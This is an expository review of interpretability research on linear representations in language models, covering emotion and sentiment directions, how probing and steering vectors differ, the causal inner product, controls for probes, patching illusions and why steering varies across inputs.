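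Davarmanesh and colleagues therefore chose, at each layer, the token that attended most to the instruction to adopt the mood or role. With this rule, the recursive feature machine succeeded 78.2% of the time on average across the five types of concept, and difference in means succeeded 74.4% of the time.

They then replaced the 0 and 1 labels with graded ones based on the token's attention to the instruction in each prompt. This raised the recursive feature machine to 94.8% and linear regression from 50.8% to 83.5%. Difference in means cannot use graded labels without modification. Radhakrishnan helped develop the recursive feature machine, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

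### From sentiment to emotions

Recent work has moved from one sentiment direction to many emotion directions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion, in which a character experienced it. The researchers averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, when the emotion should be clear, and computed

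emotion vector = average for this emotion − average across all emotions

This is a difference in means with the other emotions as the comparison group. To remove features unrelated to emotion, they also ran principal component analysis on neutral texts. They then subtracted each vector's projection onto the top principal components, which together explained half the variance in those texts.

Sentiment was again the main axis of the resulting vectors. Their first principal component correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of valence, or how pleasant an emotion is. The second correlated at 0.66 with arousal, which separates intense emotions such as outrage from quiet ones such as nostalgia. Sofroniew and colleagues treat this structure as a check on the method and do not find it surprising, since simple word embeddings might show something similar.

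The vectors also respond to context. When a user reports taking Tylenol (paracetamol) for pain, raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams increases the projection on the "terrified" vector, but only in the later layers. In the early layers, an emotion word has about the same projection whether the user claims or denies feeling the emotion. In the late layers, the projection for the denial falls to nearly zero, whereas negation reversed the sentiment projection in GPT-2. This difference makes sense because someone who is not angry does not necessarily feel the opposite of anger.

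The vectors track the emotion relevant to the current phrase rather than a lasting mood. The researchers also searched for a lasting emotional state by training a logistic regression classifier on dialogues in which characters sometimes hid their emotions. The classifier chose the right emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But the passages it scored highest in ordinary documents had little emotional content, so it had probably learned peculiarities of the dialogues.

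In another experiment, the model chose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, and the researchers turned its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector at the tokens that described an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well the projection had predicted the model's preferences.

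### Do emotion directions exist in other models?

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, repeated the extraction in two smaller open-weight models, with nine stories per emotion. At the best layer, the correlation between the first principal component and human valence ratings was 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B, close to the value for Claude.

In Apertus, the correlation was near zero in the first half of the network and exceeded 0.60 by layer 21 of 32, whereas in Gemma it peaked by layer 16 of 42 and later fell sharply. Gemma may still have retained the information in later layers, since the emotion vectors kept similar positions relative to one another, but valence may no longer have been the largest source of variation. The valence axis also pointed in different directions at different layers, so a direction extracted at one layer may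 not work at another.

The correlation with arousal also depended on which model wrote the stories. It reached 0.45 with stories written by Gemma but never exceeded 0.21 with stories written by Apertus, whichever model processed them. Human-written text can be used instead of generated stories. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) derives emotion vectors from 211,225 labelled text samples, then fits valence and arousal directions to them with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights.

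Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, returned to a single positive–negative direction and tested it in seven open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They used 448 short first-person passages about states such as serenity and dread, along with 96 neutral ones, and computed

v = (I − UᵀU)(average for positive passages − average for negative passages)

The rows of U are the ten main directions of variation in the neutral passages. Multiplying by I − UᵀU removes the components along these directions, as in the study of Claude.

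In the main experiment, each model wrote about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7", without steering. Berg and Kaiser then had the model process the same text again, adding v only during the passages about one zone. They then switched steering off and asked the model to choose a zone. The text was identical in every condition, so any effect had to come through the stored results of earlier processing, which attention uses when the model processes later tokens.

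In five of the seven models, positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone and negative steering made it less likely, in proportion to the steering strength. Random directions had much smaller effects. The other two models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, showed no robust effect. In OLMo-2-32B, the effect was almost absent before assistant training and emerged mainly during a later stage that trains on preferences between answers.

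The effect was about as large when the passages described another person's visit. The models therefore seem to store the valence as a property of the zone rather than as a record of their own experience there.

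## Are the direction that reads a concept and the one that changes it the same?

The sentiment experiments often used one vector both to read activations and to change the model's output. A vector that does one of these jobs well may do the other badly. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three claims that all go by the name of linear representation:

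1. The differences between matched pairs are parallel. For example, the step from "king" to "queen" points the same way as the step from "man" to "woman".
2. A linear probe can read the concept. For example, a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates predicts whether the next word will be French.
3. Adding a vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone. For example, it switches the next word from English to French but not from male to female.

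### Why a good probe can steer badly

Suppose the average activation is (0, 0) without a concept and (1, 0) with it, so the difference in means is (1, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The second coordinate has the same average in both classes, so on its own it carries no information about the concept. It still helps a classifier, because a high second coordinate suggests that noise has pushed up the first one too. The best linear classifier subtracts 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first, so its weight vector is (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees from the difference in means.

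The general formula is

w = Σ⁻¹ × (difference in means)

where Σ is the covariance matrix within a class, here with 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. This is Fisher's discriminant. If the noise follows a normal distribution, projecting onto (1, 0) gives an AUROC of 0.76, and projecting onto (1, −0.8) gives 0.88.

For steering, (1, 0) looks like the better choice, since adding it moves one class's average exactly onto the other's. Adding (1, −0.8) also lowers the second coordinate, in which the classes do not differ. If later layers use that coordinate for something else, the output may change in unwanted ways. Multiplying the probe by the covariance matrix recovers the direction of the difference in means: Σ × (1, −0.8) = (0.36, 0). Haufe and colleagues made this point in 2014 about linear models of brain scans.

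Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the two roles come apart in real models. They used versions of LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and computed a range of directions

(Σ + λI)⁻¹ × (difference in means)

In the example, λ = 0 gives (1, −0.8), λ = 1 gives (1, −0.4), and larger values approach (1, 0). The researchers measured λ in multiples of the average variance per dimension, which is 1 in the example. Pushing harder along any direction changes the output more, so they compared the directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text equally.

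The best directions for reading had a λ of about 1 to 3, and the best for steering had a λ between 10 and 316. The table shows the range across the three models, with steering effects relative to the difference in means.

| | Best direction for reading | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, both concepts | 0.96–0.98 | 0.60–0.89 |
| Steering effect, truthfulness | 21–64% | 100% |
| Steering effect, sentiment | 99–111% | 100% |

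For truthfulness, the best probe was a poor steering vector. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means, and a direction between the two steered 27% to 56% better. That advantage shrank in Qwen and disappeared in the other two models when the researchers used matching texts for reading and steering. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best steering direction was still closer to the difference in means than the best probe was.

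These results cover only two concepts and use directions calculated from a formula rather than trained probes. The two directions can also be nearly identical. In GPT-2 small, the sentiment directions found by logistic regression and difference-in-means had a cosine similarity of 0.99.

Researchers still commonly steer models by adding a probe's weights to activations. *RAPTOR* (2026), for example, trains a logistic probe with a penalty on large weights, tunes the penalty on held-out data and uses the resulting vector for steering. A very strong penalty would turn the weights towards the difference in means, but the penalty that gives the best predictions may not give the best steering.

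### What happens when the coordinates change

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that probe vectors and steering vectors are different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers. Suppose we double the first coordinate of every activation in a model and adjust the later layers to compensate. The activation (3, 1) becomes (6, 1), but the model behaves exactly as before.

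Suppose we double the first coordinate of every activation, so that (3, 1) becomes (6, 1). A steering vector is a step from one activation to another, so its first coordinate must double too, and (1, 1) becomes (2, 1). A probe vector's first coordinate must halve to keep its scores the same, so a probe vector that was also (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 1). The example activation's score is then 6 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 4, which equals the old score of 3 × 1 + 1 × 1. The two vectors were identical and are now 37 degrees apart.

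In general, if a matrix A transforms the activations, then

- a steering vector v becomes Av
- a probe vector w becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀw

The two rules agree for rotations but not for stretching. Yao and colleagues prove that no rule can turn probe vectors into steering vectors consistently under all such changes. To convert one into the other, we need an inner product, which defines lengths and angles, and the ordinary dot product is one of many we could choose.

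This freedom exists at the last layer, because multiplying the unembedding vectors by A and the final activations by (A⁻¹)ᵀ leaves every next-token probability unchanged. We therefore can't determine the right inner product from the model's outputs. Still, a trained model has one particular set of coordinates, and the angles measured in them are facts about that model. Yao and colleagues accept this, but want researchers to check that the angles recur across training runs before generalising.

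Steering vectors and probes also follow different rules when they are moved between models. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the activations of each pair of models, using neutral text. They moved steering vectors from model A to model B with the A-to-B map, and probes with the transpose of the B-to-A map. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's above-chance AUROC. The transferred difference-in-means vectors kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, a smaller share than the corresponding probe kept in 11 of 12 cases. Some of that loss may come from the maps, which fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text.

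### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues looked for an inner product that reflects meaning, using the last layer's final activation h and the unembedding vectors. They defined a concept by counterfactual pairs, which are words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen". Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely regardless of the other's value. Gender and language are causally separable, because English has "king" and "queen" and French has "roi" and "reine". English–French and English–Russian are not, because a word cannot switch to both French and Russian at once.

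Suppose that a tiny model has these unembedding vectors:

| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| English | king (−0.8, −0.4) | queen (0.2, −0.4) |
| French | roi (−0.2, 0.4) | reine (0.8, 0.4) |

The step from male to female is g = (1, 0) in both languages, and the step from English to French is f = (0.6, 0.8) for both genders. Each concept's differences are therefore parallel, as the first claim requires.

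The second claim follows because h · g is the log odds of "queen" against "king", which makes g a linear probe for gender. Park and colleagues consider it close to an ideal probe because it depends only on the word pairs. If French texts were more often about men, a trained probe could learn that correlation, but g could not.

However, steering with g changes language as well as gender. Adding g to h raises the log odds of "queen" against "king" by g · g = 1, but also those of "roi" against "king" by g · f = 0.6. To change gender alone, we need a vector v whose dot product is positive with g and zero with f. One solution is v = (1, −0.75), since v · f = 1 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. As in the example with correlated noise, the vector that reads the concept and the one that changes it point in different directions, here 37 degrees apart.

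A causal inner product makes causally separable concepts perpendicular. It has the form aᵀMb, where M is a matrix for which gᵀMf = 0. The dot product of Mg and f is therefore zero, so Mg is the steering vector we need, which connects the third claim to the other two.

Finding M directly would require the directions of thousands of concepts. Park and colleagues instead assume that if we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, its gender tells us nothing about its language. They can then use

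M = (covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors)⁻¹

In the example, the covariance matrix has the rows (0.34, 0.12) and (0.12, 0.16), and its inverse has the rows (4, −3) and (−3, 8.5). Mg is therefore (4, −3), which points the same way as (1, −0.75). One can also whiten the unembedding vectors, so that they vary equally in every direction, and change the activations to match. The reading and steering vectors are then the same, and the ordinary dot product is the causal inner product. The assumption leaves one number per dimension free in choosing M, and Park and colleagues chose the simplest option.

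### Tests on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested all three claims on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, most of them from the BATS analogy test. For each concept, they took the difference between the two words' vectors in each pair and projected it onto the average difference of the other pairs. For 26 concepts, these projections were clearly larger than those of 100,000 random word pairs. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats". Each concept had only 4 to 63 pairs, partly because the method needs words that are single tokens, and LLaMA-2 splits some words, such as "princess", in two.

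To test the second claim, the researchers used passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia. The French–Spanish direction, built only from translated word pairs, separated the activations for the two languages, but the gender direction did not.

For the third, they wrote prompts that LLaMA-2 would complete with "king" and added multiples of Mg to the final activation. The log odds of "queen" against "king" rose, while those of "King" against "king" hardly changed. After "Long live the", the most likely next token changed from "king" to "queen", and with the largest multiple "king" was no longer among the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most likely token became "woman".

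As the theory predicts, most pairs of separable concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. But in LLaMA-2, most pairs were also nearly perpendicular under the ordinary dot product. The causal inner product made a bigger difference in Gemma-2B, where the ordinary dot product did not reflect the concepts' meanings.

### Does whitening make everything perpendicular?

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of perpendicularity is trivial in spaces with many dimensions. In a model with six dimensions and six tokens, the letters a to f, whitening can make all six token vectors perpendicular to one another. An invented concept, such as the step from a to b, is then perpendicular to any other that shares no letters with it, such as the step from c to d, whatever the model has learned.

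Real models have more tokens than dimensions, so whitening cannot do this exactly. But random vectors in a space with many dimensions are already almost perpendicular. Their cosine similarity is typically around 1/√n in n dimensions, or 0.022 for Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions. Golechha and colleagues argue that the inner products between real concepts would have to be clearly smaller than this to be informative.

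A follow-up paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), extends the theory to categories such as mammals within animals. Golechha and colleagues used its code in their experiments and found the same perpendicular patterns for nonsense categories made of unrelated objects, and for a random, untrained unembedding matrix. They also found that joy was nearly perpendicular to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

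Lee and colleagues describe Park and his co-authors' reply for hierarchies. The vector for "animal" should be perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "mammal", and the measured cosine similarity was close to zero. A random vector r in place of "animal" does not pass this test. But Lee and colleagues consider the contrast largely trivial, because r is almost perpendicular to "mammal", so r · (mammal − r) is roughly −r · r, which cannot be zero.

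The objection seriously weakens the evidence from perpendicular concepts. It also affects the steering results, because nearly perpendicular directions would leave unrelated log odds unchanged by default. Even the rise in the target's log odds is partly guaranteed, because gᵀMg is positive for every g. Adding Mg therefore raises the average log odds over the word pairs that define g, even if the pairs are meaningless. The objection has less effect on the evidence for parallel differences, because Park and colleagues compared them with random word pairs and left out the pair they were testing. It also has less effect on the result on Wikipedia passages, because they did not use those passages to find the direction.

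Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested whether the causal inner product has a practical benefit. They used it to transfer concept directions between languages in 17 models, and compared it with a simple rotation. It beat the rotation in 50.3% of cases. A control that kept the covariance matrix's eigenvalues but randomised its directions beat the rotation in 51.0%. The directions that should encode the causal structure therefore made no measurable difference.

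Acharya and colleagues found that differences between unembedding vectors lay mostly along directions in which the vocabulary varies a lot, while differences between activations lay mostly along directions in which it varies little. We would expect this from the formula v = Mg, because multiplying by an inverse covariance matrix shrinks the high-variance components most.

The method also has a narrow scope. A pair of words can fit several concepts. "King" and "queen", for example, differ in gender, but also in their first letter and their rank in a deck of cards. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, add that concepts such as truthfulness have no specific token pairs.

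### From log odds to probabilities

Log odds can be a misleading measure of steering even at the last layer. The odds of "queen" against "king" may rise while both words become unlikely and an unrelated word takes their place. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, therefore judge steering by the model's whole probability distribution. The group includes Park, Choe and Veitch, who developed the original theory. The paper also calls adding a probe vector to an activation a "type mismatch", a criticism similar to Yao and colleagues'.

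Their alternative, dual steering, moves the activation in small steps Δh. Each step solves

(C + αI) Δh = ε × (probe vector)

where ε sets the size of the step and α is a small number that keeps the equation solvable. C is again a covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, but it weights each token by its current probability. The conversion from probe to steering vector therefore depends on the text and changes along the way, whereas the causal inner product uses one matrix for every text. The researchers prove that, without the correction α, this path reaches a given probe score with the smallest possible change to the output distribution, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

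In one test, the researchers steered Gemma-3-4B towards third-person verbs as it continued a sentence ending in "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Ordinary steering moved much of the probability to "to" in the process. Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". The gap between the two methods was often smaller when the steering vector was a difference between mean activations, which fits Sadeghi and Becker's results.

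Like the argument of Jiang and colleagues, all of this theory applies only to the last layer, whereas most probing and steering takes place in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues point out that the ordinary dot product offers a simple link between reading and changing at any layer:

(h + αv) · v = h · v + α (v · v)

Adding any vector v to a model's activations raises the reading along v, even if v represents no concept. The higher reading therefore doesn't show whether the model's answer has changed.

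### A claim that can fail

Lee and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is too vague to test. Known counterexamples already refute the claim that all features are linear, but no counterexample could refute the claim that some are, because a defender can always say the claim didn't cover that feature.

One proposal is that every claim about a linear representation name a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. The choice of feature can decide the result. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues studied a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62% to 75% accuracy. Probes for whether the stone belonged to the current player or the opponent reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. Someone who tested only for colour might have concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

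A claim should also state whether it concerns the presence of information or its use:

- Presence: some weights W and constant b predict the feature from the activations, with an average error on the dataset no larger than a tolerance chosen in advance.
- Use: a specified edit to those activations changes the model's output in the way that a change in the feature should.

A successful probe supports only the claim that a feature is present, because later layers may not use what the probe reads. For sentiment, a test of use could be whether swapping the component along a given direction, at a given layer of Pythia 1.4B, flips at least half of the model's answers on the Treebank phrases. At its best layer, the DAS direction passed this test, and the logistic regression direction failed it. The definition does not require the edit to use the probe's weights, so one vector can show that a feature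 is present and a different vector can show that the model uses it.

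## How can one tell whether a direction stands for the concept?

A direction that separates formal from informal emails may track formality, or it may track length, topic or a few words. Each test of whether the model represents or uses a concept rules out only some of these alternatives.

### New examples and random labels

Accuracy on the training examples is no evidence if there are too few of them. A linear probe on activations with 4,096 dimensions can fit almost any 4,097 examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. The first test is therefore to measure accuracy on examples that were not used to find the direction.

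A random split into training and test examples may not be enough to show that a probe has found the concept, because the same words occur in both. A probe for parts of speech, for example, can label "dog" correctly in a test sentence by memorising that it was a noun in the training sentences. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise this way. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag in every sentence, so a probe can only learn the tags word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

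The table shows their results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network could memorise almost the whole random assignment, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The control can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was 0.6 points less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe can identify the word more easily from the first layer.

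*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that activations may contain the information needed for the random task. Its own prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The objection is reasonable, because an activation usually identifies its word, and the word determines the random tag. Low selectivity therefore shows that a probe could have memorised words, but not that the concept is absent.

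The random labels also have to preserve the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Success depends on the activation's position in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels only among activations at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

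### What the wording gives away

A probe can have high selectivity, meaning that it predicts the real labels much more accurately than random ones, without detecting the concept itself. Randomizing the labels breaks their link to the concept, but also to everything that accompanies it. If formal texts are longer, for example, a probe for formality can easily pass this control by using only text length. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, nonetheless treats high selectivity as a sign that activations encode the property.

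In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) found a direction in Qwen3-0.6B that separates 200 maths problems from 200 factual questions with an AUROC of 1.000. A probe with random labels scored 0.48, so the direction passed that control. However, length alone reached 0.66, even after Nabi had matched the two groups for length, and a classifier based only on word frequencies reached 0.991. The direction may represent something like reasoning, but differences in vocabulary could explain almost all of its success.

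Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reporting every probe score together with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score that one can reach from simple features of the input, such as word counts. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The useful number is then

share of headroom = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling matters because a change in the data can lower a probe's score even when the model's representation stays equally good. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies and probed them for the studies' total precision. On a new kind of data, the probe's R² (the share of variance it explains) fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The share of headroom (how far the R² gets from floor to ceiling) was therefore 78% on the original data and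 82% on the new data.

Garg then computed floors for four well-known studies of language models. The table shows some of the results. The ceiling for every score is 1. The scores for places are R² values, and the rest are accuracies.

| What the probe predicts | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide (Llama-2-70B) | 0.61 | 0.91 | 77% |
| Location of places in New York City (Llama-2-70B) | 0.33 | 0.36 | 4% |
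| Othello squares as black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |

The baseline for places uses only the spelling of the name, which may include a borough or a street number. The baseline for Othello uses the record of who placed each stone and ignores later flips. The probe for the player's own stones offers evidence that the model computes these flips, but the linear probe for black and white does not, because it does worse than the baseline.

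Research on truth shows why it also matters which way the wording points. In one 2023 test, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on true and false statements about cities, with and without "not", and tested them on negated statements about Spanish translations. Garg's floor for this test was 0.50, no better than guessing. The probes scored 0.96 on Llama-2-13B and 0.99 on Llama-2-70B, so wording learned from the city statements cannot explain their accuracy.

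A second transfer went from statements that one number is larger than another to statements that one is smaller. The floor was 0.00 because the wording that makes a "larger" statement true makes the matching "smaller" statement false, so a classifier that learned the wording got every answer wrong. The probes scored 0.07 on the smaller model and 0.55 on the larger one. Both beat the floor, but a probe should also beat chance, and 0.07 is far below chance and 0.55 is close to it. Garg doesn't calculate a share of headroom when the floor is so far below chance.

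A high floor can also make a probe's result inconclusive. Published probes identified a user's age, gender, education and social status from Llama-2-Chat's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy, but a word-based classifier reached 92% to 98%. The conversations came from chatbots playing users with these attributes, so the text was full of clues. The model may still represent its users' attributes, but testing this would require conversations with fewer clues. Floors also depend on the chosen features, and a better text classifier could raise any of them.

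### Comparing edits with random directions

A direction that passes these tests carries information about the concept. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers edit activations along the direction. Ablation removes the activation's component along the direction to test whether the model's answer depends on it. Patching replaces that component with the one from another input to test whether this is enough to change the answer. Steering adds a chosen multiple of the direction to the activation to measure the effect on the output.

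Any large enough edit will change the output, so each of these tests needs a comparison with random directions. In Tigges and colleagues' sentiment experiments, swapping the component along a random direction flipped only 0.6% of the answers on real reviews.

Comparing the concept direction with a random one is only fair if the edits are equally large. Suppose an activation has length 100 in 4,096 dimensions, and its component along the concept direction is 20. Its component along a random direction is typically about 100/√4,096, or 1.6, so removing the concept component moves the activation more than twelve times as far. The random ablation could look harmless even if every edit of length 20 ruined the output. A better control subtracts a random vector of length 20. Swaps have the same problem, because two prompts usually have similar projections on a random direction. A result like 0.6%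 may therefore partly reflect how small the edits were.

Random directions are also an easy standard to beat. Activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, and a concept direction often lies mostly along those with high variance. A stricter control is to shuffle the labels, recompute the difference in means and scale it to the length of the original. Another is to use the direction of an unrelated concept.

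If ablating a formality direction makes letters less formal but also ungrammatical, the edit may simply have damaged the model. Researchers should therefore also measure fluency, accuracy on unrelated tasks and neighbouring concepts such as politeness in the same runs.

An ablation that has no effect is also hard to interpret. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work in which later parts of a model compensated for a missing component. A model may therefore normally use a direction even though removing it changes nothing. The paper's own experiments concern the opposite error, in which patching a direction has the expected effect although the model does not normally use it.

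### Patching can wake an inactive pathway

Makelov and colleagues explain the problem with a tiny network. It takes a number x, computes the three hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs

0 × first value + 2 × second value + 1 × third value = x

Only the third value carries the number to the output. The first value varies with x but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

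Now take the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which leaves out the third value completely, and patch along it from the input 5 into the input 1:

- hidden values for 1 = (1, 0, 1), with a projection of 0.71
- hidden values for 5 = (5, 0, 5), with a projection of 3.54
- patched values = (1, 0, 1) + 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71, 0) = (3, 2, 1)
- output = 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5

The network now gives the answer for 5 because the patch copied a difference in the first value, which has no effect, into the second value, which the network otherwise never uses. The direction only seems to carry the number. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

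This can easily happen in the feedforward layers of transformers. In GPT-2 small, such a layer turns 3,072 hidden values into an output with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden values have no effect on the output. The researchers used sentences in which Mary and John visit a shop and which end with "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the model should add "Mary". They used DAS, which learns a direction from its effect on the output, to look for a direction that represents which of the two names comes first. They then patched along it to make the model answer "John".

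| What they patched at layer 8 | Reduction in the score gap | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward layer, all hidden values | −8% | 0.0% |
| Feedforward layer, DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its ineffective part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its ineffective part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

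The score gap is the difference between the scores for the right and the wrong name, so a reduction above 100% means that the model scores the wrong name higher on average. The feedforward direction seems misleading, because most of its effect disappears without its ineffective part, and patching all the hidden values together does not reduce the gap at all. The residual-stream direction, whose ineffective part is whatever three important attention heads do not read, passes both checks. The residual stream is also a safer place to look, because every contribution to a token's later processing has to pass through it.

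The researchers found an even more effective direction in the feedforward layer after replacing its weights with random numbers. Optimising a direction can evidently succeed even where training has stored nothing, so a fair control for DAS is to run it again on a randomised component.

Several developers of DAS disagreed with this account. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and argue that such directions reflect how networks spread information over many values. They also argue that a good direction can fail if the part that doesn't affect the output is removed. In the tiny network, (0, 0, 1) is clearly a good direction, but part of it has no effect on the output, because raising the third value by 2 and lowering the second by 1 cancel out. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching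 along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5.

This counterexample works only if the vector is left short. It gives 5 again once the vector is scaled to length 1, as patching along a direction requires. But the same two steps turn the misleading direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) into exactly the same vector, so that direction also passes the check. The check cannot separate good directions from bad ones in such a small network, where Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial, so the GPT-2 results are more informative.

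Wu and colleagues have two objections to the experiments. First, the feedforward direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. The score gap can shrink by half without changing an answer, for example if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a large shift from one component matters, because several components usually contribute to an answer. Second, a further experiment on factual recall trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may not apply to any other fact.

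Despite their dispute, both groups conclude that the feedforward layer in GPT-2 contributes little to this task. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they flipped about 70% of answers with a direction in the residual stream and 4% with one in the feedforward layer.

### Why does steering work on some inputs and fail on others?

A direction can steer well on average and still fail on many inputs. In 2024 Tan and colleagues found that a steering vector's effect varies with the dataset used to build it, the concept and the individual input. AxBench, a benchmark from 2025, compared steering vectors with other ways of controlling a model. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any of the tested methods that edit activations, although difference in means was among the best methods for detecting concepts.

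How well a direction separates the two groups of examples does not reliably predict whether steering with it will work, according to *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026). The paper offers a geometric explanation.

Gao and colleagues compare the activation for each prompt with the activation for the same prompt plus an instruction to express the concept. The difference between the two is the ideal steering vector for that input. An ordinary steering vector comes from many examples, so it points in a somewhat different direction. One can split it into a part along the ideal vector, which moves the output towards the concept, and a perpendicular part, which may speed this up or hold it back, depending on the input. They picture the ideal vector as the axis of a cylinder, with some sectors around it where a perpendicular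 push helps and others where it does not.

In the conference slides *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, Gao (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for help with a crossword and the researchers steer the model towards C/C++ syntax. With some sideways pushes, the answer soon turns into an introduction to programming, while with others the model keeps giving crossword tips for longer.

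The helpful sectors are hard to predict because an ideal step mixes several concepts, and different mixtures can add up to the same step. If three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), the step (2, 0) could be twice the first or the sum of the other two. This ambiguity is unavoidable when a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions.

Gao and colleagues tested the account on Gemma-2B and LLaMA2-7B with 100 concepts. When they shrank the perpendicular part of the steering vector, the concept appeared only at greater steering strengths, but the text stayed coherent for longer. Removing that part completely gave the most stable output. These results are good evidence that the two parts of the vector do different things. They are less useful as a practical method for steering, because finding the ideal step for an input requires a prompt that already produces the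 concept.

The evidence that the sectors are unpredictable is weaker. Inputs with similar ideal steps did not respond to steering at similar strengths (the correlation was −0.034). The theory predicts this, but noisy measurements would produce the same result. Researchers should report how many inputs moved in the intended direction and how many moved the other way, because an average shows neither number.

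### Directions that survive a change of dataset

A direction often fails on new data because something else went along with the concept in the training examples. Suppose 95% of the harmful prompts in a dataset use role-play and 95% of the harmless ones are direct requests. Let harm move an activation by (1, 0) and role-play by (0, 2). The difference in means is then

(1, 0) + (0.95 − 0.05) × (0, 2) = (1, 1.8)

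The dot product with this vector is 1 for a direct harmful request at (1, 0) and 3.6 for a harmless role-play prompt at (0, 2), so the harmless prompt wrongly ranks higher.

Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, address this with a method called CARE. It needs a label for each example's setting, such as "direct" or "role-play", as well as for the concept. It then learns one shared direction w₀ and, for each setting, a correction r perpendicular to w₀:

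score = w₀ · activation + r · activation + constant

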